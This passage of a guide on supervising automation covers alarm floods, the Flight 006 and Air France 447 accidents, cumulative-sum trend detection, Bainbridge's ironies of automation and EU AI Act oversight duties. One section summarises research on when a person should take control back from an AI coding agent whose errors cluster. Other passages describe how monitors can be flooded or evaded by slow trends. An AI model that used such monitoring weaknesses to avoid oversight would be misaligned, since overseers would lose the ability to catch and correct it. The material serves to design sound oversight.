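The Milford Haven refinery installed suppression software in 1995, after learning that a sister refinery used it, and moved to a second-generation version in 1997. This suggests that the refinery found the software worthwhile, but Process Engineering does not give the alarm rates before and after that would show how well it worked. CSB's account of the changes at Toledo describes what the refinery now measures but does not report a reduction in alarm floods.

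The Toledo alarm log allows a rough estimate instead. In the 75 minutes before the fire, the console received 765 alarms, or 102 every ten minutes. They came from 203 different sources, and the six most frequent accounted for 47.2 per cent of the total. Removing those six would have left about 54 alarms every ten minutes. If deadbands and delays had limited each of the 203 sources to a single alarm, there would still have been 27 every ten minutes.

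CSB concluded that these techniques would have made the flood more manageable and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. The flood would convincingly have been more manageable, since the alarm rate could have fallen by almost three quarters. But it is less certain that the operators could have stopped the naphtha, because they would still have faced nearly three times the rate that defines a flood. To get below that rate, the refinery would also have needed to suppress alarms that followed from the same upset, or shut the unit down earlier to keep the upset from spreading.

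### When almost every alarm is false

Most alarms in a refinery alarm flood are accurate in the narrow sense that the level or pressure really has crossed its limit. But when a detector has to infer harm from indirect signs and harmful events are rare, most of its alarms will be false, even if it is very accurate.

Suppose a detector examines a million events a day, of which 20 are harmful. It catches 99 per cent of the harmful events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones:

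true alarms = 20 × 0.99 = 19.8

false alarms = 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are true = 19.8 / (19.8 + 1,000) ≈ 1.9%

A supervisor who dismissed every alarm would be right 98 per cent of the time but would stop nothing. The detector also produces too many alarms, about 1,020 a day, which is more than twice the threshold for action in Emerson's table. If each takes five minutes to examine, reviewing them all would take 85 hours a day.

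The rarity of harmful events causes this result, so a detector's error rates alone are not enough to judge how useful its alarms will be. If 20 out of every 1,000 events were harmful, about 95 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A supplier who tests a product on a sample with many harmful events can therefore report excellent results that the buyer will not see in daily use.

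Making the detector more sensitive barely helps, since it already misses only one harmful event every five days. Reducing false alarms helps much more. One way is to add a second check that examines only the events the first detector flags. Suppose this check confirms 95 per cent of the harmful events it receives and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The table compares the results.

| Arrangement | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Share true | Harmful events missed per day |
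|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 19.8 | 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.2 |
| Detector that catches every harmful event | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 0 |
| Detector with a tenth of the false alarms | 19.8 | 100 | 17% | 0.2 |
| Original detector plus an independent check | 18.8 | 10 | 65% | 1.2 |
| Original detector plus a check that shares its weaknesses | 18.8 | 200 | 9% | 1.2 |

With an independent check, the supervisor receives 29 alarms a day instead of 1,020 and can examine them all in less than two and a half hours. About two thirds of them are true. But the two checks together miss six times as many harmful events as the detector alone, for the same reason that two safety channels are more likely to miss an emergency when both must agree. An organisation can find some of these missed events by keeping the rejected alarms in a separate list and reviewing a sample when the supervisor has time.

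The last row assumes that the two checks tend to fail together, as similar sensors can, so the second wrongly confirms 20 per cent of the first detector's false alarms instead of 1 per cent. An attacker who wanted to flood the supervisor could also choose harmless events that trigger both. The organisation needs to test the second check on the first detector's false alarms. Testing it on ordinary harmless events would not reveal the problem, because the first detector already handles most of those correctly.

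## Show trends early enough to intervene

An alarm sounds when a measurement crosses a limit, but most automation exists to keep measurements inside their limits. Suppose a tank develops a leak, and an automatic controller opens the supply valve to hold the level at 50 per cent. As the leak grows, the valve goes from 40 per cent open to 60, 80 and finally 100. A supervisor watching only the level would see almost no change until the valve can open no further and the level begins to fall.

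### The autopilot on Flight 006

An autopilot concealed a growing problem in this way on 19 February 1985. China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outer right engine failed to respond to a demand for more power. A minute and a half later, the engine went out. The stronger thrust on the left now pushed the aircraft to the right. A pilot would correct this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot could not move the rudder, so it turned the control wheel further and further to the left. The US accident investigators took these figures from the flight recorder for NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986):

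| Time | Control wheel | Bank angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | Close to the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

At about 10:14:50 the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster and regain speed. The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 30,000 feet before he could level it. Two people suffered serious injuries.

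For most of the time before the dive, the captain's main instruments showed little sign of a control problem. The wings looked almost level, and the heading changed by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. He was focused on the falling airspeed. The control wheel was turning in front of him, but he did not regularly check it, and his hands were not on it.

The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and named over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The investigators thought the crew had more than enough time, since crews on two earlier flights had dealt with the same engine problem safely. The psychologist Donald Norman, however, argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that once the autopilot reached its limit, the crew did not have enough time to work out what was wrong.

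The delay in these accounts is measured from different moments. The captain disconnected the autopilot 3 minutes 40 seconds after the engine first failed to respond, but only 67 seconds after the wheel reached its limit. About 70 per cent of that longer period had therefore passed before the autopilot began to lose control of the bank angle. When a change is slow, detection can also take longer than estimated. In a 1992 letter, the NTSB warned that pilots might not notice the slow roll from one autopilot failure within the three seconds that official guidance assumed.

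Norman describes a luckier crew, whose autopilot was compensating for a fuel leak on one side. The captain saw that the control wheel had turned to the right only after the flight engineer noticed that a tank was emptying when it should not have been. Norman imagines that a first officer flying by hand would probably have remarked, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more," whereas the autopilot made the same corrections without alerting the crew.

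Norman did not think automation was the root of the problem, because a silent human colleague can hide trouble too. He pointed to a commuter aircraft that crashed in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, perhaps by a heart attack. The first officer noticed nothing odd when the captain did not answer his calls, because the captain hardly ever answered them.

According to Dekker and Woods, the supervisors who let trouble escalate at the Hoogovens steelworks in the Netherlands in the 1970s also often could not tell whether to intervene or what kind of intervention would help. Their hesitation was reasonable, because adding their own correction to the automation's could push the process too far the other way.

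### Six practitioners and an aircraft without a radio

People who see a problem early must still decide what to do about it. Dekker and Woods studied that decision by asking four working air traffic controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot to handle an emergency under the proposed rules for free flight. The controllers had almost 14 years' experience on average. Because no free flight system existed, the researchers prepared mock pages from future handbooks and still pictures of a future radar screen, which the group could draw on as they talked.

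In the scenario, two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio. Its altitude reporting also failed, just after its crew had announced a climb. The last reported altitude was 33,000 feet, but one participant pointed out that the aircraft could by then be at 37,000. The group could not agree on whether the crew would continue to their home base or land at the nearest suitable airport. Someone proposed asking the airline whether engine data showed the aircraft climbing, but this would have taken a lot of coordination.

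The group then worked through a series of interventions, each less forceful than the one before:

| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Take control of all incoming aircraft and space them five miles apart | It would be a "mad scramble", and the spacing might be twice what was necessary |
| Leave the crews in charge, but have them announce each manoeuvre first | A controller busy with the emergency could not handle so many messages |
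| Take control of only the leading aircraft | Nobody would know what the aircraft behind them were going to do |
| Warn incoming crews about the aircraft | Nobody could tell them where it was going |

"Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" one controller finally asked. Another suggested that the incoming crews would have a better view of the aircraft on their collision-avoidance displays. But those displays depend on other aircraft's altitude reports, and this aircraft had stopped sending them.

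Dekker and Woods identified three choices in the discussion: when to intervene, how broadly (how many aircraft to control) and how deeply (how much authority to take from each crew). The group did not agree on any of them. The choices also constrained one another. An early intervention had to be broad, because it was not yet clear which aircraft the problem would affect. That meant more work for the controllers, delays for many flights and objections from pilots who could see nothing wrong. A late intervention could be narrow, but it had to be deep, because the controllers would have to give a few aircraft detailed instructions as the situation deteriorated.

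Dekker and Woods describe a double bind in deciding when to intervene. Supervisors who step in early have little evidence to justify it, while those who wait for more evidence have little time left to act. Dekker and Woods doubt that experience would help much. Supervisors tend to intervene earlier after a close call, but when an early intervention succeeds, they can't see whether it was necessary. They may therefore gradually return to waiting longer, until another close call occurs.

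The experiment reveals the difficulties well but cannot show how common they are. Six people discussed one scenario as a group. Dekker and Woods deliberately set no time limit so that the participants would explore as many possibilities as they could. With aircraft converging on a live screen, controllers might have settled for an imperfect plan, or they might have done worse. Other scenarios in the same research programme, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, produced the same links between the three choices. There seems to be no published repeat with more participants and a time limit, so the claim that no amount of training could remove the double bind goes beyond the evidence.

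### Why an alarm does not remove the dilemma

If a computer decides when the supervisor should step in, someone has to set the alarm threshold in advance, without knowing the particular case. With a low threshold, the alarm sounds before there is much reason to act, and with a high one, the supervisor takes over in the middle of a crisis. The supervisor may know that the alarm has come at the wrong moment but can't do much about it.

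An alarm of this kind also divides the work too sharply, because the automation does everything until the alarm sounds and the person does everything afterwards. Dekker and Woods would have the automation continuously report how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that a supervisor could investigate why and perhaps make a small adjustment before taking over. In another of their scenarios, controllers found it easier to tell aircraft which area to avoid than to give each one a route, and thought this would be enough. A limited step like that is easier to justify early than a full takeover.

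They also recommend displays that let supervisors recognise a pattern at a glance and see what is likely to happen next. The overview screen on the Honeywell console met the first requirement, but it showed the measurements that the automation was trying to hold steady. A similar display of bank and heading would have looked almost normal on Flight 006 until the autopilot had reached its limit. The supervisor also needs to see the automation's effort, how fast it is growing and roughly when it will run out:

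time left ≈ (limit − present effort) / rate of increase

At 10:12:30, the autopilot on Flight 006 was using 31 per cent of the wheel movement available to it. By 10:13:10, it was using 87 per cent. A display that drew attention to this increase would have given the captain 100 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot. Any forecast of when the wheel would reach its limit would have been rough. The wheel had moved 13 degrees in the previous half minute, and at that rate it would have reached its limit in about 7 seconds. It took 33 because the movement slowed. A supervisor should treat an estimate like this as a reason to look, but not as a precise measure of the time left.

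Neither Norman nor Dekker and Woods tested such a display, and Norman admitted that designers did not yet know how to provide this feedback well. Spoken or written comments could easily become a nuisance, which is why the controllers in the experiment rejected having every crew announce its intentions. A gauge that supervisors can check when they choose is probably safer than a stream of messages.

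### Adding up small changes

In slower processes, the sign of growing effort may be a small increase in how often the automation has to act. Suppose an automatic controller makes 10 corrections on an average day, and the average rises to 13. On any one day, 13 corrections would be unremarkable. The cumulative sum method detects the change by adding up the daily excess:

S = max(0, previous S + x − mean − k)

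Here *x* is today's count, *mean* is the normal average and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm sounds when *S* rises above a chosen level, *h*. The sum never falls below zero, so a quiet month cannot offset a later increase.

The usual choice for *k* is half the increase that the organisation wants to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that this gives the fastest detection of an increase of that size for a given rate of false alarms. To detect a rise of 3, *k* should therefore be 1.5. If *h* is 12, the sum gains an average of 13 − 10 − 1.5 = 1.5 a day and reaches the alarm level in about eight days. Daily counts that average slightly more than 13 might produce this:

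| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 12 | 15 | 11 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| S | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 8 | 11.5 | 14 |

The alarm sounds on day 8, although no count has been higher than 15. The supervisor can also use the sum to investigate. It has been above zero for eight days, which suggests that the change began around day 1. Dividing the sum by eight and adding the mean and *k* gives an estimate of the new average: 10 + 1.5 + 14/8 = 13.25.

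A fixed limit of 20 a day would usually take much longer. The next table assumes that corrections occur independently, so the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The figures for the cumulative sum are approximate.

| Alarm rule | Average time to detect a rise to 13 | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Count above 20 | 40 days | 630 days |
| Count above 18 | 14 days | 140 days |
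| Cumulative sum, *h* = 12 | 8 days | 180 days |
| Cumulative sum, *h* = 18 | 12 days | 1,000 days |

Lowering the fixed limit to 18 speeds up detection but produces more than four times as many false alarms. With *h* at 18, the cumulative sum detects trends faster than the fixed limit of 20 and produces fewer false alarms. The organisation still has to balance early detection against false alarms.

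The cumulative sum loses its advantage when the change is large. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the two methods for normally distributed measurements. When the average shifts by one standard deviation, which is close to the rise from 10 to 13, a cumulative sum takes 10.4 observations to detect it and a fixed limit takes 43.9. When it shifts by three, the fixed limit is slightly faster, at 2.0 observations against 2.6. A single day with 22 corrections would cross the limit of 20 immediately but raise the sum from zero to only 10.5. Organisations therefore often use both methods together.

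After an attempted repair, the sum can restart at half of *h* instead of zero, so that the alarm sounds sooner if the repair has failed. In the same comparison, this cut the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average interval between false alarms fell only from 465 observations to 430.

All of this depends on knowing what is normal. If the software keeps recalculating the mean from recent data, a slow increase may raise the mean and so go unnoticed. A seasonal change in workload can raise the count when nothing is wrong, and an attacker may keep activity low enough to hide within a trend. The alarm level is still a threshold, with the drawbacks that Dekker and Woods describe. Displaying the sum itself reduces these drawbacks, because a supervisor who sees it reach 6 or 8 can look into the cause without having to take over.

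### A model of when to take control

The cumulative sum indicates that something has changed, but not whether the supervisor should take control, how much to check or when to hand control back. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, treat these as one problem for a person supervising an AI agent on a long project. Their starting point is that errors may come in clusters, since an agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file and then misinterpret what happens next. They represent this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the expected rate of further incidents:

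current rate = baseline rate + what remains of the effect of each past incident

For example, suppose the baseline rate is 0.1 incidents an hour, and each incident raises the rate by 0.4, an increase that halves every hour. If one incident has just happened and another happened an hour ago, the current rate is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7 incidents an hour, seven times the baseline.

Yan and colleagues first checked whether an agent's past errors help predict later ones. They fitted models to logs of coding agents and tested them on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 incidents. Including past incidents improved the predictions of when errors would occur, by an amount equivalent to making each incident about 21 per cent more likely under the model. History also helped in a second dataset of 9,017 decisions. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory. Their error labels were provisional,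 and they chose the larger test set after earlier exploration.

They then trained a program to supervise a simulated project. The program could either let AI work autonomously or have a person direct the work and decide how much to check. Its score rose with progress and fell with labour, instability and handovers, so a higher (less negative) score is better.

| Arrangement | Score, starting with AI in control | Score, starting with a person in control |
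|---|---|---|
| Learned supervision, using the timing of past incidents | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned supervision, without that timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | – |
| Person always in control | – | −96.0 |

In an example run, the program became more likely to take control after incidents. During quiet periods under human control, it checked less often and became more likely to hand control back. Without information on when past incidents occurred, it did worse than leaving a person in charge throughout.

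The best amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the project started under AI control, a person was in charge 0.9 per cent of the time if the clustering effect was half its standard strength, 46.4 per cent at standard strength and 73.6 per cent at 1.5 times that strength. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut the human share from 76 per cent to 13.7 per cent. More expensive handovers made the program more likely to keep whichever arrangement it started with. An organisation would therefore need to measure its own costs and how strongly its incidents cluster before using such a model to set staffing.

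These results come from a simulation in which the researchers assumed that checking would make further incidents less likely. The program controlled only how likely a handover was at each moment, so it could not guarantee an immediate takeover. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a critical incident may need a separate emergency override.

The general advice to tighten supervision after an incident resembles the engine-failure procedure in the training manual for Flight 006. Pilots were to adjust the rudder until the control wheel was nearly centred, disconnect the autopilot, finish correcting the aircraft by hand and switch the autopilot back on. The captain knew about the engine and could have followed this procedure, but he did not notice how far the aircraft had rolled until he disconnected the autopilot. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees every incident promptly. They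 expect that delays in detection would let incidents accumulate before anyone took over, which could justify keeping a person closely involved even when nothing appears wrong.

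## Keep the supervisor able to take over

Noticing a problem early helps only if the supervisor can then take over the automation's work. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to take this ability away. The paper remains a standard reference on the subject.

### Bainbridge's argument

The argument starts with designers who regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. They automate what they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody could specify well enough for a machine. The operator usually still has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

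Taking over requires manual skills that fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while beginners tend to make it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation, and an expert who is out of practice may be unable to tell whether the process is responding badly because of the fault or because of a clumsy correction.

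Diagnosis suffers too, because people remember best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never gain the same experience. Supervisors also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a supervisor who has to act quickly after an alarm has no time for this.

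Bainbridge thought that people could not monitor well for long when almost nothing happened. Making them keep a log would not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what the numbers are. The organisation installed the computer because it decides faster and considers more variables than a person can, so the supervisor cannot check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

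Supervisors of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Bainbridge supported this argument mainly with reasoning and a few early studies. Later experiments support some of its steps better than others.

### What the experiments found

The claim about monitoring is based on vigilance research. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them as the session went on. Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is a stronger claim than Mackworth's finding that detection declines, and most supervisors have more to do than watch one pointer. Results from driving are less clear. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*,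 report that earlier studies disagree about whether partial automation changes drivers' workload and how much they look away from the road.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, then made the system fail so that they had to take over. People who had been relying on the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide what to do. The loss was smaller when they had kept part of the decision. Endsley and Kiris attributed it mostly to people receiving information passively instead of working with it. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) reports a similar result from an experiment on weapons release. People responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but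 left the final release to them than when the computer did everything.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the automation did more, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and coped worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. An organisation could therefore automate the analysis and leave the choice to a person when there is enough time for one to decide. Otherwise, it has to expect supervisors to take over less effectively and compensate for this in other ways.

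Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and essentially unpredictable. This is a good reason not to apply a figure from a laboratory task to a refinery, but it doesn't justify assuming that refinery operators are immune to the same effects.

The evidence supports Bainbridge's claim about manual skill less well than her claim about diagnosis. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising failed instruments.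 Training that only has pilots fly by hand could therefore miss the skills that have faded most.

Automation can also free people to think. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in conditions such as abnormal weather, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single task better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator. Keeping people busy with manual work is therefore a poor remedy when they are already overloaded.

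Supervisors may also accept a wrong output because a machine produced it, a tendency called automation bias. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found this bias whether the aid did more of the task or less. Some people did not check the other information they had. Others looked at information that contradicted the aid without taking it in, like the pilots who opened the right page and still missed the error. Seeing the aid fail affected people more strongly than seeing it work.

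Evidence from nuclear control rooms remains thin. One promising approach is adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between the person and the machine as conditions change, for example when the operator is overloaded. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed the research in *Adaptive Automation* and found that this approach improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. A smaller body of work suggested that it also helped operators recognise and recover from failures. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (December 2025) covers failures of the digital equipment itself, but it revises a 2010 draft and draws on existing studies and plant experience. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes a facility that could supply newer evidence.

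### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, two copilots were flying an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris while the captain was out of the cockpit, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), which summarizes the findings of BEA, the French accident investigators. Shortly after 2:10 a.m., ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The flight control system rejected the inconsistent readings, as designed. It disengaged the autopilot and autothrottle and, as the Flight Safety Foundation explains, switched to a mode with fewer protections against leaving the flight envelope.

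The crew knew at once that they had to fly the aircraft, but they had to work out for themselves that the airspeed was unreliable. According to *A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009*, the false readings lasted 29 seconds on the left-hand display, 54 seconds on the standby instrument and up to 61 seconds on the right-hand display. One copilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. According to the timeline in The Independent's *Final verdict on Air France 447*, it stalled about a minute after the autopilot disconnected and hit the sea about three minutes after the stall. All 228 people on board died.

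A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots did not recognise the stall. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that neither copilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure or had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The warning was confusing because it stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected the reading, and could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. According to *Flying*, BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds, as well as better simulators and more realistic exercises.

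This accident illustrates each part of Bainbridge's argument. The automation flew the routine part of the flight, then handed control to pilots who had not practised for the unusual conditions they faced. It also withdrew some of its protection at the same moment. Because the normal mode prevents stalls, pilots have little opportunity to learn how the aircraft behaves without that protection.

But a successful takeover was possible. Other A330s had met the same kind of icing without crashing. The engines were working, and all the airspeed displays recovered within about a minute. Holding roughly the pitch and power used in cruise would probably have kept the aircraft flying until then. The crew needed a simple first response that would keep the aircraft safe while they worked out what had happened.

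### What a takeover requires

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift. Where that is too dangerous or expensive, they need a simulator. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so exercises should also teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems.

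Airlines have found this hard to put into practice. *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes a pilots' safety forum where an audience member complained that the industry expected crews to deal with malfunctions by hand, but normally required them to use automation from take-off until a few minutes before landing. David Woods, the co-author of the free-flight study, told the forum that in the mid-1990s researchers had recommended more practice with cascades of events, and that the industry still had not taken this seriously. These were experts' opinions, but they fit the simulator results, because practising cascades trains diagnosis as well as handling.

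The supervisor also needs enough spare capacity to take over. Suppose one person oversees 12 automatic controllers, each of which needs a takeover on average once every 100 hours, and each takeover lasts an hour. If the requests are independent, the chance that at least one of the other 11 needs help during a takeover is:

1 − e^(−11 × 0.01 × 1) ≈ 10%

A takeover would happen about every eight hours, and another request would arrive during a takeover about every 80 hours. A shared fault could also make several controllers hand over at once. The average workload on a quiet day is a poor guide to these overlaps, so the organisation should allow for them when it sets the number of controllers per supervisor, and should arrange for a second person to help.

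At the handover, the automation should report what it was doing, what it can no longer do and what it will do next. For the leaking tank described earlier, a useful message might read: "Level steady at 50%. Supply valve 90% open, up from 60% an hour ago. Fully open in about 20 minutes at this rate. Valve will stay at its present position until you change it." The message "Automatic control off" alone would leave the supervisor to reconstruct all of this. Even with a good message, people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, so the organisation has to add this switching time to its estimate of diagnosis time.

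A safe state can provide the extra time. Bainbridge's advice depends on how quickly trouble develops and what it costs to stop:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Shutdown is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can wait several minutes | Let a person work out what is happening, then act |
| There is less time, but a standard first response would keep the process stable | Have operators practise that response until it is automatic, and automate any steps they cannot fit in |
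| Failure takes seconds and gives no warning | Use a reliable automatic response, or do not build the process if failure would be unacceptable |

An aircraft cannot simply stop, so its safe state has to be a stable way of flying. Flight 447 belongs in the third row.

Supervisors need both a way to stop the automation and the authority to use it. A supervisor who must justify every stop to a production manager may wait too long. On the other hand, Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The organisation should let supervisors stop the automation without permission in defined circumstances, and review the stops afterwards without punishing reasonable mistakes. Where stopping is itself dangerous, as with emergency cooling, supervisors should instead have the authority to move the process to a specified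 safe state.

### Test monitoring with planted exceptions

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding kinds of effective oversight. In a handover, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person recognises bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. An organisation should decide which kind it is relying on, because each requires a different test.

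To test the handover, a takeover drill should begin with the automation partway through a problem and give supervisors only the information they would have in reality. The organisation then measures how long each crew takes to bring the process under control, including time spent on the extra steps that an automation failure would create. Some drills should end with the supervisor correctly leaving the automation alone, or crews will learn that every drill calls for a takeover.

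Planting fake exceptions in ordinary work tests whether supervisors notice errors. Airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into the X-ray images of real bags. The screener has to respond before learning that the threat was artificial. Monitoring displays for automation could similarly show a simulated fault, such as a controller that keeps increasing its effort without success. The test must not trigger any real action, and a real problem must be able to interrupt it.

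Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted exceptions avoid some of this risk if supervisors learn straight afterwards that the automation had not failed. But they may also lead a supervisor to dismiss a real exception as a test, so the rule should be to respond to every exception before finding out whether it was planted.

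A test with few planted exceptions gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If a supervisor catches 16 of 20, the rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. With 160 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 74 and 85 per cent. A small team may need to combine several months of results to tell whether a new display has helped.

A high detection rate can also come from interrupting too often. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell exceptions from ordinary cases from the willingness to raise an alarm:

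d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a rate into a distance on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The table compares two hypothetical supervisors, each of whom sees 1,000 cases, one of which is a real exception.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted exceptions caught | 90% | 70% |
| Ordinary cases interrupted | 20% | 2% |
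| d′ | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Needless interruptions per 1,000 cases | 200 | 20 |

Supervisor B is better at telling the cases apart, although A catches more exceptions. If a missed exception would be catastrophic and interruptions do little harm, the organisation may still prefer A's caution. It could also ask B to intervene on weaker evidence.

Tests that use planted exceptions probably overstate how well people detect real ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching simulated X-ray images missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Planting exceptions makes them more common, which may improve attention but also makes the test easier than the job would be without them. The measured detection rate may therefore not last if an organisation stops planting exceptions. The tests also cover only the problems that someone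 thought to include, so a good score is weak evidence that people would catch unfamiliar ones.

To test for synergy, the organisation has to compare outcomes with and without the supervisor's interventions, in a simulator or by reviewing past cases. It has to count the cases where the automation was right and the supervisor made things worse.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some organisations to provide this kind of oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in critical infrastructure and safety components of some regulated products. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

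- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must each confirm a match independently before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Separately, Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

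Article 14 does not set a minimum detection rate, a maximum takeover time or a schedule of drills. Requiring supervisors to be aware of automation bias is also weaker than requiring them to avoid it. An organisation could meet much of the wording with a training course and a stop button, without showing that its supervisors can oversee the system effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares simple checklists, which may miss ineffective oversight, with tests of overseers' performance, which cost more and depend on the setting. Takeover drills and planted exceptions are performance tests.

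None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Act affects aviation indirectly, by requiring officials to take Article 14 and related requirements into account when they write rules for AI safety components.

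One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) updated that month.

Many automated security systems may fall outside Article 14. Recital 55 of the Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* examples include a tool that the Commission does not consider high-risk. It watches a power grid's communication networks and alerts security staff, but works independently of the equipment controlling the grid. The example therefore does not show how the law would apply to a tool that could disconnect that equipment.

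## Apply the method to automated security responses

Security teams supervise software that can disconnect a computer, lock someone out of an account or block traffic from an address. These actions are forms of containment, meaning they stop an attack from spreading while people work out what has happened. Deciding how much containment to automate raises the same questions as in a control room or cockpit, including how long a person has to decide and how much harm a wrong action would do.

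### From event to rollback

An automated response usually goes through six steps:

1. **Event.** A computer or network device records something, such as 40 failed logins in a minute.
2. **Detection.** Software compares the event with a rule, or with normal behaviour, and raises an alert.
3. **Verdict.** A rule, a model or a person decides whether the alert indicates an attack and how serious it is.
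4. **Playbook.** The verdict selects a prepared sequence of steps for that kind of attack.
5. **Action.** The software carries out the steps, with or without someone's approval.
6. **Rollback.** The software or a person undoes the action when it expires or turns out to be a mistake.

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory system for school and college networks that handles everything after detection. Fixed rules set the severity of each alert and choose the playbook. When the risk is high, the system can block the source address immediately if the organisation's policy allows it. When the risk is medium, an administrator has to approve the block. Low-risk addresses go on a watchlist, and repeated activity can escalate them.

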